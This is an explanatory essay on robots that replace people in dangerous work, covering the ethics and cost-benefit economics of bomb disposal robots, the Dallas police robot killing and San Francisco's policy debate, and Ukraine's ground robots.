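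*Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* (Ord 2014) argues that whether a machine is worse also depends on what it replaces. A drone that replaces a high-flying bomber may spare civilians, because it can fly closer and see more. A drone that replaces soldiers on the ground might kill more civilians, since soldiers can look at a target directly. Ord adds that early figures from Pakistan pointed the other way, with drones killing 17 intended targets per civilian and Pakistani ground forces killing three or four. Such comparisons should therefore rely on casualty counts rather than intuitions about which method is more careful.

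Other machines move the risk to someone else. About 500 civilians died in NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, while NATO had no deaths. Its crewed aircraft flew high for safety, and the military ethicist Martin Cook noted that they would have bombed more precisely from lower down. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this risk transfer. Michael Walzer, a leading theorist of just war, holds that soldiers should accept some extra danger if that is what it takes to spare civilians. Olsthoorn replies that a drone may lower the risk to both groups, in which case insisting on a pilot aboard would endanger local people merely to prove the pilot's courage.

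*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) treats the fair redistribution of risk as the central moral question about autonomous weapons, ahead of who is to blame. The question applies to civilian machines too. A driverless lorry removes all the risk to its driver, but if it hit slightly more cyclists than a human driver would, it would shift risk onto people who never took the job or its wages. A bomb robot doesn't raise this problem on most calls, because the police have already cleared the street.

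A machine may also take away something that the worker values. Bomb disposal robots took over the walk to the bomb and left the technician with the rest of the job, including nearly all of its skill. A robot that fells trees or hauls nets may leave the logger or the fisher with nothing to do, and they would lose their independence, crew and income along with the danger. Strawser's principle does not consider such losses separately. They could count only as part of making the world worse, and someone would have to weigh them against the deaths the machine prevents.

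Even where every condition holds, the principle assumes that a machine is already available. The police department in Jenkins's example already owns its robot. A department without one has to decide whether to spend the money on a robot or on something else, such as ambulances. Gross (2015), in *Is There a Duty to Use Drones?*, raises the same difficulty for states. Gross concludes that no treaty or custom obliges them to use drones, and that a universal duty would either stop poorer states from defending themselves or, more likely, make them lawbreakers. The UN clearance teams in Iraq, for whom robots were unworkable partly because of their cost, can hardly have broken a duty to use them.

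### Putting a price on risk

Economists have a method that supplies both the rate of exchange and a test of whether to buy. It starts from wages. If two jobs need the same skills and one is more likely to kill, employers will usually have to pay more to fill it, and the difference is a wage premium for risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra £250 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly chance of dying. On average the added risk kills one of them each year, and together they receive £2.5 million for bearing it. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum used in policy to value a small reduction in many people's risk of death, expressed per death prevented:

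VSL = wage premium ÷ added risk = £250 ÷ (1/10,000) = £2,500,000

The £2.5 million figure applies to small risks but not to large ones. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for that sum, and few people would accept a one in three chance of death for £830,000.

Inferring a value from what people do, as in the wage example, is called revealed preference, while asking them in a survey what they would pay is called stated preference. The British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), recommends surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is lacking, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent. Wages are imperfect evidence too, because dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, such as hours, location and required qualifications. Workers also can't bargain over a risk they don't know about, and those with few alternatives may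 accept the danger for little extra pay.

The British government valued each death prevented on the roads or railways at £1.14 million in 2000 prices, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002). Adjusting for growth in prices and incomes since then gives roughly £2.5 million today. The US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million, roughly four times as much after currency conversion. Part of the gap arises because the American figure is based on studies of wages and the British one on a survey. Neither figure measures money actually spent. Francis (2018) points out in *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society* that the Department for Transport itself warns that its values do not represent actual costs.

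With a VSL in hand, the rule for buying a machine is short:

buy if deaths averted × VSL > cost of the machine

The table below applies the left-hand side to American jobs, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 death rates and a VSL of $13 million. It shows the value of removing a worker's entire risk of fatal injury.

| Occupation | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Value of removing the risk, per worker per year | Over ten years |
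|---|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | $14,400 | $144,000 |
| Roofers | 48.7 | $6,300 | $63,000 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| Average worker | 3.3 | $430 | $4,300 |
| Registered nurses | 0.4 | $50 | $500 |

Counting injuries and disease would raise all these figures, but the pattern would probably hold. A machine that protects four loggers for ten years could cost more than half a million dollars and still be worth buying for the deaths it prevents. For truck drivers, the value of safety is a small fraction of the wage, so a haulier that buys a driverless truck saves far more on labour than it gains in safety. For nurses, the value of safety would barely cover the price of a tablet computer. Even for loggers, it is well below a full salary, so it is hard to tell whether an employer who replaces workers with machines wants to protect them or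 to cut the payroll.

### Whether a T4 pays for itself

The T4 project costs the British government £640,000 per robot. Rearranging the rule gives the number of deaths that each robot must avert to justify its price:

deaths each robot must avert = £640,000 ÷ £2,500,000 = 0.26

That is about one death for every four robots, or 13 for the whole fleet. The number depends on the price of the robots. The supply contract alone is worth at least £14.4 million, and up to £21 million with add-ons, according to Shephard Media's *British Army orders 50 L3Harris T4 EOD robots*. The larger T7 cost up to £55 million for 56 robots, according to DE&S's *New £55m contract for Harris T7 bomb disposal robots*, and that was several years earlier, when prices were lower.

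| Purchase | Cost per robot | Deaths each robot must avert | Deaths the fleet must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, minimum contract | £288,000 | 0.12 | 6 |
| T4, contract with add-ons | £420,000 | 0.17 | 8 |
| T4, whole project | £640,000 | 0.26 | 13 |
| T7 | £982,000 | 0.39 | 22 |

An American buyer would need the robots to prevent far fewer deaths to justify their price. Shephard Media converts £21 million to $26 million, and at that rate a £640,000 robot costs about $790,000. At $13 million per death prevented, each robot would have to prevent 0.06 deaths, or three for a fleet of 50. Whether the same robot is worth buying therefore depends on the price a government puts on risk.

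Thirteen technicians is a lot, given that the whole Northern Ireland campaign killed 20 and such deaths are now very rare where the T4s will work. Ord's advice to compare a machine with what it replaces makes the test harder still. The Army already had the T7, so the T4 should be credited only for calls that the T7 could not handle, such as a bag in the aisle of a train. It is conceivable that technicians would have died on three of those calls during the robots' working lives, but very unlikely that they would have died on 13.

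Saving technicians' lives is only part of the benefit. Bomb disposal teams attend thousands of calls a year, according to DE&S. If the T4s went to 2,000 of them a year for 15 years, the project would cost about £1,070 a call, excluding later maintenance. Reopening a railway station an hour sooner is easily worth that. So the robot is probably a good purchase, but much of the case for it is speed and convenience to the public. The usual argument that bomb robots save technicians' lives is much stronger for the first robot a force buys than for a later, better one.

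The Treasury calls a break-even figure like the 13 deaths a switching value, meaning the value of one assumption at which a project stops being worth its cost. *The Green Book 2026* recommends working one out when nobody can put a price on a benefit, then asking whether the required value is likely. It also tells officials not to reject a project merely because its priced benefits fall short of its costs, though such projects need rigorous scrutiny.

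The calculation applies to the decision to buy the robots, not to a commander's decision to use one. Once the Army owns a T4, the £640,000 is spent, and sending the robot to a bomb costs little more. A commander who left it in the truck because the fleet had failed a cost-benefit test would be exposing the technician to unnecessary risk, which Strawser's principle forbids.

### Consent, pay and the appeal of danger

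Adults in Britain and the United States choose to work in bomb disposal and logging, often for higher pay. Spending money to protect them from risks they agreed to take might therefore seem wasteful, or even condescending.

Volunteers' consent is too limited to support this objection. A technician who volunteers agrees to walk up to a bomb when someone has to, not when a commander didn't take the trouble to unload the robot. A soldier also can't renegotiate pay at the edge of the cordon or easily refuse the order. Strawser's principle concerns what the person giving the order may ask, and a volunteer's consent to necessary risks doesn't justify ordering them to take unnecessary ones.

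Consent does affect how much an employer should spend on safety. If fully informed loggers would rather have $14,400 a year than a machine that keeps them safe, an employer who spends $30,000 a year on the machine is buying them something they value at less than $14,400. The rule for buying already accounts for that choice, because its VSL is based on what workers accept. It no longer does so when the workers were badly informed or had nowhere else to go. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in a report on military robots for the US Navy, list consent and informed consent as separate factors in whether a risk is acceptable. A new logger who has never heard that the job kills about one worker in 900 each year has given consent, but hardly informed consent.

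Making a job safer can also leave workers worse off. Suppose a job raises a worker's yearly risk of death by 1 in 500 and pays an extra £5,000 a year for it. If the danger and the premium both disappear, a worker who would have accepted the risk for no less than £5,000 loses nothing, but one who would have accepted it for £2,000 is worse off by £3,000 a year. If a machine takes the whole job, both may lose far more.

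The Treasury's method can partly account for who bears such losses by multiplying each group's gains and losses by a weight. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3, with both incomes adjusted for household size. For workers whose households live on 70% of the national median, the weight is about 1.6, so a loss of £1,000 counts as £1,600. That strengthens the case for retraining or compensating them. It rarely justifies keeping the dangerous jobs, since that would mean letting some of them die so that the others can keep earning extra pay for the risk.

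It is harder to compensate workers for lost standing. Olsthoorn finds that civilians are more attached to the idea of the soldier who braves death than members of the armed forces are, and that the dominant view within the forces is that uneven odds are a good thing. Bomb technicians lost less standing than one might expect when they began using robots, probably because people admire their judgement as well as their nerve, and they still need that judgement to use a robot. Drivers and loggers whose whole job goes to a machine keep no part of the work that people might admire them for.

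Some people want the risk itself. Adam Smith, who argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that unpleasant work has to pay more, also noticed that the dangers of a life of adventure attract young people to a trade. Strawser's principle doesn't rule out climbing mountains or fishing alone in winter when nobody has ordered the person to do it. Even an employer might reasonably let a willing mountain guide lead clients on foot, since the climb is the point of the trip.

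The purpose of a technician's courage is to protect other people by making the bomb safe. A technician who asked to go forward in person for the challenge would put the evidence at risk, endanger anyone who had to attempt a rescue, and risk leaving a family in grief, all for private satisfaction. Practice would be a better reason to approach a bomb when a robot could go instead, since technicians need manual skills for when the robot fails, but they can practise on training devices that can't kill them.

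### Cheaper ways to save a life

The money might save more people elsewhere. England's Safer Roads Fund spent £195 million on improving dangerous A-roads, which should prevent 2,700 deaths and serious injuries over 20 years, according to Road Safety GB's *Safer Roads Fund will deliver £1.25bn social benefit* (2026). That is about £72,000 per death or serious injury prevented. The Road Safety Foundation's *Saving Lives on Local Roads* estimates £5.30 of benefits for every pound spent. To match that return, a £32 million robot project would need to produce £170 million of benefits, equivalent to preventing 68 deaths.

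The Treasury tells officials not to use such ratios to compare projects with different objectives. That stops a department from abandoning bomb disposal because road safety scores better, but a taxpayer could still fairly ask why the state should spend more to save a technician's life than a driver's. Strawser's principle offers a partial answer, because it rests on what a commander owes to someone under orders. The state has duties to drivers too, but it doesn't order them onto the road as it orders a technician onto the platform. That supports spending somewhat more per death averted, but not without limit.

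The robot should also be compared with cheaper ways of making the same job safer. The Army's soak times and written rules in Northern Ireland cost far less than developing robots, so a fair calculation would assume such procedures are already in place and count only the additional deaths that the robot averts. It would also include any harm to the public from the procedures, since a bomb can still explode in the street while the technician waits. Where a rule is enough, as with a ban on standing under a half-cut tree, it should be adopted before a machine is considered.

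### Removing the body and handing over the judgement

The moral and economic arguments both depend on getting the technician away from the bomb, and remote control already keeps the technician behind the cordon. Software that picked the aim point and fired the disruptor would not prevent any more deaths by adding distance, so the economic benefit from distance would be zero at any value of a statistical life (VSL). The software would need another benefit, such as better aim, to justify its cost.

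Strawser's argument covers only weapons that a person controls or supervises, according to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024). Some critics feared that drones would lead to weapons that choose their own targets. Strawser replied that this is not inevitable, and that states could ban such weapons while keeping the drones. The reply is logically right, but the warning about convenience concerns habits, and a ban on autonomous firing would last only as long as people kept observing it when breaking it would save them time.

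Riesen thinks Strawser's principle should be widened to forbid unnecessary psychological and moral risk as well as lethal risk, because soldiers who decide to kill from a safe distance can still suffer trauma and guilt. Autonomous weapons would spare soldiers that decision and spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers, commanders and regulators. Riesen compares this to replacing a lone commander with a panel of eleven who vote on a strike. Even if both were equally likely to choose rightly, Riesen argues, the panel would be better, because eleven people who share the guilt suffer less than one person with all of it.

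The argument could extend to bomb disposal. A technician whose shot sets off the bomb and destroys a family's home may feel guilty for years, and letting software make the choice would relieve some of that guilt. But this is a separate argument, and it assumes that bearing responsibility is mainly a harm, when responsibility also makes people careful. Riesen accepts that a drone pilot who shares the blame might take less care, but replies that a machine will behave the same however the blame is shared. The designers and testers who decide when the machine is good enough could still become careless if they bear only a small share of the guilt.

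Riesen also says that the case holds only if the machine matches the average performance of systems that keep a person in the loop, and that only evidence can settle whether it does. For a bomb squad, that would mean trials in which the software and experienced technicians choose aim points on the same devices, including some that a skilled bomb maker has built to deceive them. A robot's ability to carry the disruptor safely to the bomb does not show that the software can choose aim points as well as a technician.

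## Police robots that killed: Dallas and San Francisco

In the early hours of 8 July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a bomb disposal robot to kill a gunman. American police had never deliberately killed anyone with a robot before. An officer drove the robot by remote control and a person set off the explosive it carried, so the robot had no more autonomy than on a bomb disposal call.

### The standoff

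Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, opened fire at about 9 p.m. as a protest against police shootings of black men was ending. He killed five officers and wounded nine other officers and two civilians. After a gun battle of about 45 minutes, police cornered him on the second floor of a community college. He had an assault rifle, and the plasterboard walls around the officers did not stop bullets.

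Negotiator Larry Gordon spoke with Johnson for more than four hours, according to NBC DFW. Johnson told Gordon that he would die by Gordon's bullet or his own. At one point Johnson started firing again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman, a new tactic* (2016). About two hours into the talks, the police chief, David Brown, asked the SWAT team for a creative plan that would keep other officers out of the line of fire. Brown described the conversation in CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) and said the team improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes.

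The idea came from Jeremy Borchardt, who specialised in getting the team through doors and walls, often with explosives. *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) recounts the options the team rejected first. Tear gas might have brought Johnson out shooting, and many officers had arrived without gas masks. Firing heavy rifles through the wall meant guessing where Johnson was, and students might still have been in the building. A robot could hold a shotgun, but it moved so slowly that Johnson would probably have disabled it before it fired.

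A bomb carried by a robot only had to get close to Johnson. Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused to consider a pound of explosive, because the team normally used a few grams and the blast wave could injure officers in a confined space. Hertel also feared that pulling the team back to a safe distance would let Johnson escape. Borchardt won the argument, and Brown gave the final approval. The team attached about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to the arm of a robot that the department had bought in 2008 for $151,000. The operator drove it up to a brick wall. Johnson was on the other side, and the explosion killed him. The robot's arm had minor damage.

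The new task was close to ones robots already did. Bomb squads use robots to place charges beside bombs, and police had used them to carry flashbangs, which stun people with light and noise, to barricaded suspects. The manufacturer offered a shotgun mount and a tear gas dispenser. For a couple of months before the shooting, Borchardt had been using a borrowed robot to set small charges on doors, which was often safer than sending officers to the threshold. In Dallas the robot again carried something dangerous to a place where an officer would be at risk, but this time the purpose was to kill the person there.

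The same police force had handled another gunman differently a year earlier. In June 2015 a man in a van told Dallas negotiators that the vehicle was rigged with explosives. A police marksman shot out the engine and then shot the man through the windscreen, according to MPR News' *Dallas police chief* (2015). Because the van might have exploded, police then sent in the robot to confirm that he was dead, which was the kind of job it was built for.

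On 31 January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved in Johnson's death. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* notes that prosecutors must put every police shooting before a grand jury, so the hearing was not itself a sign of suspicion. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence for a criminal charge, not whether the police chose the best option. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that officials withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiation. The public must therefore judge the decision mainly from the accounts of the police who made it.

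### Whether the killing was necessary

Brown told reporters that the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma" and that he would make it again to save officers. The defence of the decision is that a police marksman could lawfully have shot Johnson, and that the robot achieved the same result with less danger to police. According to the Dallas Observer, Brown said that trying to get a marksman into position would have exposed more officers.

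Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a critic of armed robots, accepts the legal part of this defence. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* (2016), he explains that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a robot, a gun or a fist. Courts ask whether the person posed an imminent threat to others and whether lethal force was a reasonable last resort. If it was, Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk favours the robot, since it would be wrong to send an officer down the hallway for no gain. But the principle assumes that the killing was justified, and the robot's critics question whether it was.

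They object that police are allowed to kill because someone's life is in danger, and a robot removes some of that danger. Under American law, officers may use deadly force against a suspect who threatens serious harm to them or to others. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, adds that courts defer heavily to officers because they often have to make split-second judgements while fearing for their lives. An officer working a control panel from behind cover is in a different position, because if a suspect shoots only at the robot, the immediate threat is to property. The Atlantic's *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (2018) argues more generally that the right to kill an attacker becomes unclear when one side cannot die.

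Distance alone doesn't make a killing unnecessary, however. A marksman on a roof may be safe and still be justified in shooting a man who is about to kill a hostage. In Dallas, Johnson was still a serious threat to other people after the robot arrived. Officers were inside the building with him, he had said he wanted to kill more of them, and Borchardt's greatest worry was that he would slip out.

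The better version of the objection is that a robot gives police alternatives to killing. Officers who have to approach a gunman themselves may have no choice but to shoot, but officers with a robot can often watch, wait or try something less deadly. *Policebots Revisited* (2025) discusses the philosopher Keith Abney's argument that if police can send a robot to kill someone, they can also send one to subdue them. Police have since used robots this way. Later in 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, according to *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023). In Lubbock, Texas, a barricaded man threw a sheet over a bomb squad's robot to stop it from firing tear gas into his hotel room. The operator shook off the sheet, fired the gas, and drove the robot on top of the man when he crawled out of the window, according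 to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*.

Neither case was as dangerous as Dallas, where gas might have brought out a man with a rifle who expected to die. But the Dallas police had more time than the phrase "last resort" suggests. The explosion ended the standoff at about 2:30 a.m., more than two hours after Brown asked for a plan. That was long enough to fetch gas masks, though not to guarantee that Johnson would surrender, and the usual allowance for split-second judgements hardly applies. On the public evidence the killing was probably justified, but Brown's claim that there was "no other option" is harder to accept without the withheld transcripts.

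Explosives can also harm bystanders. The bomb appealed to Borchardt because it needed no precision, but that imprecision would make it a terrible weapon in a standoff with hostages or in a block of flats. Stanley points out that force may be unconstitutional if it is so unreliable that it is likely to harm bystanders. Operators also see less through cameras than they would in the room, and the link to the robot may fail.

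Stanley mainly fears over-use. Robots make lethal force easier and safer for police to apply, so officers could justify them with an extreme case and then use them in ordinary ones. In remarks reported by the Future of Life Institute, the law professor Ryan Calo agreed that the time to worry would be when such use became routine. The institute also notes the counterargument that frightened officers sometimes shoot when they needn't, and that officers out of danger may be calmer.

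Neither prediction has been tested much. Police in the United States have not used lethal force by robot since Dallas, according to the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school. That counts against a quick slide into routine killing, but some police remained interested and asked for permission to do it again.

### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

A California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from elected officials for certain military-style equipment, including remote-controlled ground vehicles. The police must write a policy for each type, setting out its permitted uses. San Francisco's police had 17 robots, mostly for bombs and hazardous materials, and none was fitted with a lethal weapon.

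According to Government Fleet, the draft policy allowed police to use the robots to kill if a threat to life was imminent and officers could not subdue it after trying other kinds of force or de-escalation. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) ruled out guns, but a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed person was hiding, or to incapacitate or disorient that person. The department acknowledged that such a charge could kill. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise its use. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy by eight votes to three.

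The department presented this as permission to keep using its robots as it always had, while also saying that it had never before addressed the use of force by robot. Both claims may be true, because the department had no written rule on robots and force before AB 481. Dallas, similarly, seems to have had only a general rule allowing officers to use any available weapon when deadly force was justified. The law required San Francisco's police to state publicly what they might do, which gave people a chance to object.

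On 5 December dozens of protesters gathered outside City Hall, joined by the three supervisors who had voted against the policy. One of their signs read "We all saw that movie... No Killer Robots", according to CBS News' *San Francisco "killer police robots" plan put on hold* (2022). Supervisor Dean Preston complained that the public had not had enough time to comment. The next day the board reversed itself and sent the question back to a committee.

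The supervisors could reverse their decision because a city ordinance needs two votes. Five of them changed sides between the first vote and the second, which went eight to three against lethal use, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*. Police in nearby Oakland had also sought authority for armed robots that autumn but backed down before San Francisco voted.

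In that week the supervisors had learned how many of their constituents objected. The robots hadn't changed, and nobody had disproved the police chief's argument that a robot might one day stop a mass killing. Public opposition is a legitimate reason for elected officials to change their minds, though it doesn't settle whether the first vote was mistaken. The benefit they gave up was real but probably small, since officers in a country with thousands of police forces had used a robot to kill someone only once.

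### The rules in 2026

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* now prohibits using robots "as a deadly force option." Police may still use robots to assess suspicious devices, serve warrants, arrest suspects and respond to critical incidents. Operators must first complete a six-week FBI course, and the department must log every use.

The ban depends on people obeying that sentence, because the department still has the equipment for a Dallas-style attack. The same policy allows explosive breaching charges in encounters with barricaded suspects, and the department has two disruptors that fit on a robot. The policy also does not explicitly forbid using robots for non-lethal force, such as firing tear gas.

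Annual reports are meant to show whether police are following the rules. In 2024 Preston accused the department of failing to produce the required report, according to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven't disclosed the latest in military gear they may* (2024). Reporting has since resumed, and the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven uses of ThrowBots, small camera robots that officers throw into a building to look for suspects. The department used its other ground robots only in training, and recorded no injuries or violations involving any of them.

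Its drones were used far more often, with about 1,122 deployments between January and August 2025 for patrol, criminal investigations and emergencies. In Chula Vista, near San Diego, police drones had answered more than 16,000 calls by 2023, according to Isaacs and colleagues. So far police have delegated much more watching than killing to machines. Watching also attracts less opposition, since each flight costs little and seems to do little harm, and police don't need an emergency to justify it.

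Rules elsewhere are patchy. In May 2026 the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 to ban weaponised robots, with prison sentences of 18 months to five years, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). But the bill would let police use them for bomb disposal or against imminent threats, which could cover a case like the one in Dallas. Police would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere that an officer would need one to enter. The bill was still pending on 20 July, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), and the legislature's formal session was due to end on 31 July.

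The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all use of force by robots, including non-lethal force, while a task force studies the effects. It argues that police oversight is too weak to make such force safe, and that without regulation there is little to stop departments from arming robots. Including non-lethal weapons is the most debatable part of the proposal. Stanley expects police to overuse them because the stakes seem lower, but a moratorium would have prevented the Lubbock arrest, in which the suspect came out alive. A rule like San Francisco's, with a requirement to report each use of gas or physical force, would keep that option and show whether police were overusing it.

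Joh recommends a separate ban on police robots that use force without human input, at least until there are rules on control, security and accountability. The ban would not have covered the Dallas robot, which police controlled remotely. When the robot maker iRobot announced a partnership with the stun gun company Taser in 2007, one of its vice presidents ruled out letting a robot use force on its own. Joh points out that this was company policy, which could change once the technology allowed robots to do so.

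## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's army sends robots towards the front about a thousand times a day in its war with Russia, mostly to carry ammunition and food. These uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs) are usually driven by remote control. At first they replaced soldiers on dangerous errands, much as bomb disposal robots replaced technicians on the walk to the bomb. Within about two years, some units had begun using them to assault Russian positions.

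### What the robots do

Aerial drones now watch the ground near the front so closely that almost any movement there can be deadly. Trucks can still bring supplies to depots in the rear. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how soldiers used to carry them onward by pickup, then by all-terrain vehicle or motorcycle, and finally on their backs. Robots took over much of this last stretch. UNITED24 Media reports an estimate that moving 500 kilograms to a position can take ten soldiers, while one robot can carry the same load and make several trips in a night.

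DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to track events on the battlefield, records the number of logistics and evacuation missions the robots carry out each month. *Robots at work* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives the figures to August, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the October figure.

| Month, 2026 | Logistics and evacuation missions | Average per day |
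|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,664 | 555 |
| July | 19,940 | 643 |
| August | 25,143 | 811 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The growth is probably real, because the supply of robots grew too. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground vehicles to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. But units log only successful missions, so the count doesn't show how often robots fail. Units also earn points, which they can spend on equipment, for each mission they log. This encourages them to record every trip as well as to use robots, so some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

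Robots evacuate wounded soldiers, a job that otherwise exposes a medic and stretcher-bearers to drones. They also lay and clear mines, string barbed wire and tow wrecked vehicles, according to Channel 24's *НРК замінять значну частину солдатів у логістиці і бою*. Fighting is a small part of their work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which pioneered robot assaults, about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat, Bidochko reports.

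In the best-known combat task, a tracked robot armed with a heavy machine gun defended a position for 45 days in 2025 with no soldiers beside it, its unit said. An operator fired the gun remotely, and the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. The robot guarded the position well, but Kirichenko points out that soldiers still have to clear and hold buildings when small groups of Russian troops slip into a town.

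### Steering, jamming and automation

The operator drives the robot from a room behind the front, using its cameras. Before a robot sets out for a wounded soldier, a reconnaissance drone usually checks the road for damage and Russian ambush drones. Commands reach the robot by radio or through Starlink, the satellite internet service. The radio signal typically carries about seven kilometres, or up to 30 if a small aircraft relays it, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

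Starlink terminals need GPS to find their satellites, so heavy jamming can cut the link. Trees can also interrupt it. CEPA recounts one evacuation over 1.7 kilometres that took two and a half hours because the connection dropped every five metres, stopping a wounded man on an open road more than 300 times. Eugene, who navigated, attributed his survival to luck and guessed that 95 of 100 such missions would fail.

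Kirichenko notes that ground robots are still harder to jam than aerial drones and harder to spot than trucks. Their main weakness is that they are slow. Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman who founded an aerial reconnaissance support centre, told LB.ua in *Evacuating wounded from kill zone* (2026) that they average seven to ten kilometres an hour at best. That gives Russian pilots time to find them and fly small explosive drones into them. Russian forces also scatter mines from the air along the robots' routes. One unit of the Third Army Corps, to which the 3rd Assault Brigade belongs, loses about three robots a day to air attack.

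Lost links are the main reason to automate the driving. TENCORE, a manufacturer, told Militarnyi (*Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026) that it and the 429th Achilles Brigade tested a navigation system called AI KIT on a 17-hour combat mission in late August 2026. The software looks for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles, judges whether the ground is passable, and follows preset rules when it is not. It can judge whether the robot can get past an obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a wrecked car, without identifying it.

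TENCORE called this the first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. Another Ukrainian regiment made the same claim for a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without its operator stepping in, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. This limits where the method can be used, since soldiers cannot always survey a road under enemy drones. TENCORE is still working on robots that keep moving with no operator, communications or GPS, and thinks most of the missions units have requested require this ability.

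Automated driving is one case in which more autonomy makes people safer. A robot that can drive itself can keep moving when it loses its link, instead of stopping and leaving its passenger exposed. The operator can also watch for mines and ambushes instead of steering. Units have shown less interest in automating other steps. TENCORE's vehicles can already unload themselves at the end of a route, but no unit has asked for them to do so when communications are down.

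Bidochko reports that in July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired on targets with a machine gun that had an AI-assisted targeting system. "AI-assisted" could mean that software steadied the aim or that it marked the targets, which are very different tasks to delegate. The head of the ground robot department at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, says that the operator remains central.

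### Evacuations that never arrive

A deputy battalion commander in the 38th Marine Brigade estimated that robots fail to reach their positions four times out of five, according to the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026). The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* (2026) attributes the figure to a battalion, but it was one officer's spoken estimate about one part of the front.

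Other units have done better. In 2025 a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that the company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one of them through operator error. Both accounts may be accurate, since terrain, jamming and the number of Russian drones differ along the front, and a robot can survive a mission it fails to complete. The Kyiv Independent also reports that Russian drones had begun to target robots intensely in a sector where the robots had previously moved smoothly, so a success rate from last year may not hold this year.

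If each attempt had an independent one in five chance of success, an evacuation would take five attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in seven attempts would be about 79%. In the most famous rescue, a soldier waited 33 days with a tourniquet on while six robots failed to bring him out. The seventh brought him out on a 64-kilometre round trip, according to Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*. Bidochko thinks losing the robots was justified, because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground. That reasoning is sound when robots are available, but four of the six lost in that rescue belonged to neighbouring units, which then had fewer to carry their own supplies and wounded.

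Lutsenko goes too far in saying that a modern ground robot is suitable for bringing back the dead and "nothing more", since the Third Army Corps alone reported evacuating more than 600 wounded soldiers with robots in its first year, according to Censor.NET's *Biletskyi* (2026). But robots still account for a small share of medical evacuations nationally, up to 0.3% according to soldiers quoted by UA.News. That article wrongly credits the whole country's mission count to the National Guard, so its figures need some caution, but even a share ten times larger would be small.

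When a robot fails, people can also end up facing the danger it was meant to spare them. In August 2026 a drone was hunting a robot in open fields at dawn, with two wounded soldiers strapped to it. Vladyslav Polskyi, a company commander, drove out to collect them in a pickup without body armour or jamming equipment. Lutsenko and others want more armoured vehicles, driven by people or by remote control. He reckons that the vehicles would cost 30 to 50% of what soldiers' deaths would otherwise cost the state budget, an argument that resembles the one for the value of a statistical life. Bohdan Korylchuk, the head of a National Guard corps's medical service, wants a combination of slow robots, fast robots and armoured vehicles, and expects that enough of them would cut evacuation from eight hours to three.

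### Counting the lives saved

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times in three months, but that figure was the number of missions. His defence ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) more cautiously describes each mission as lives "potentially saved".

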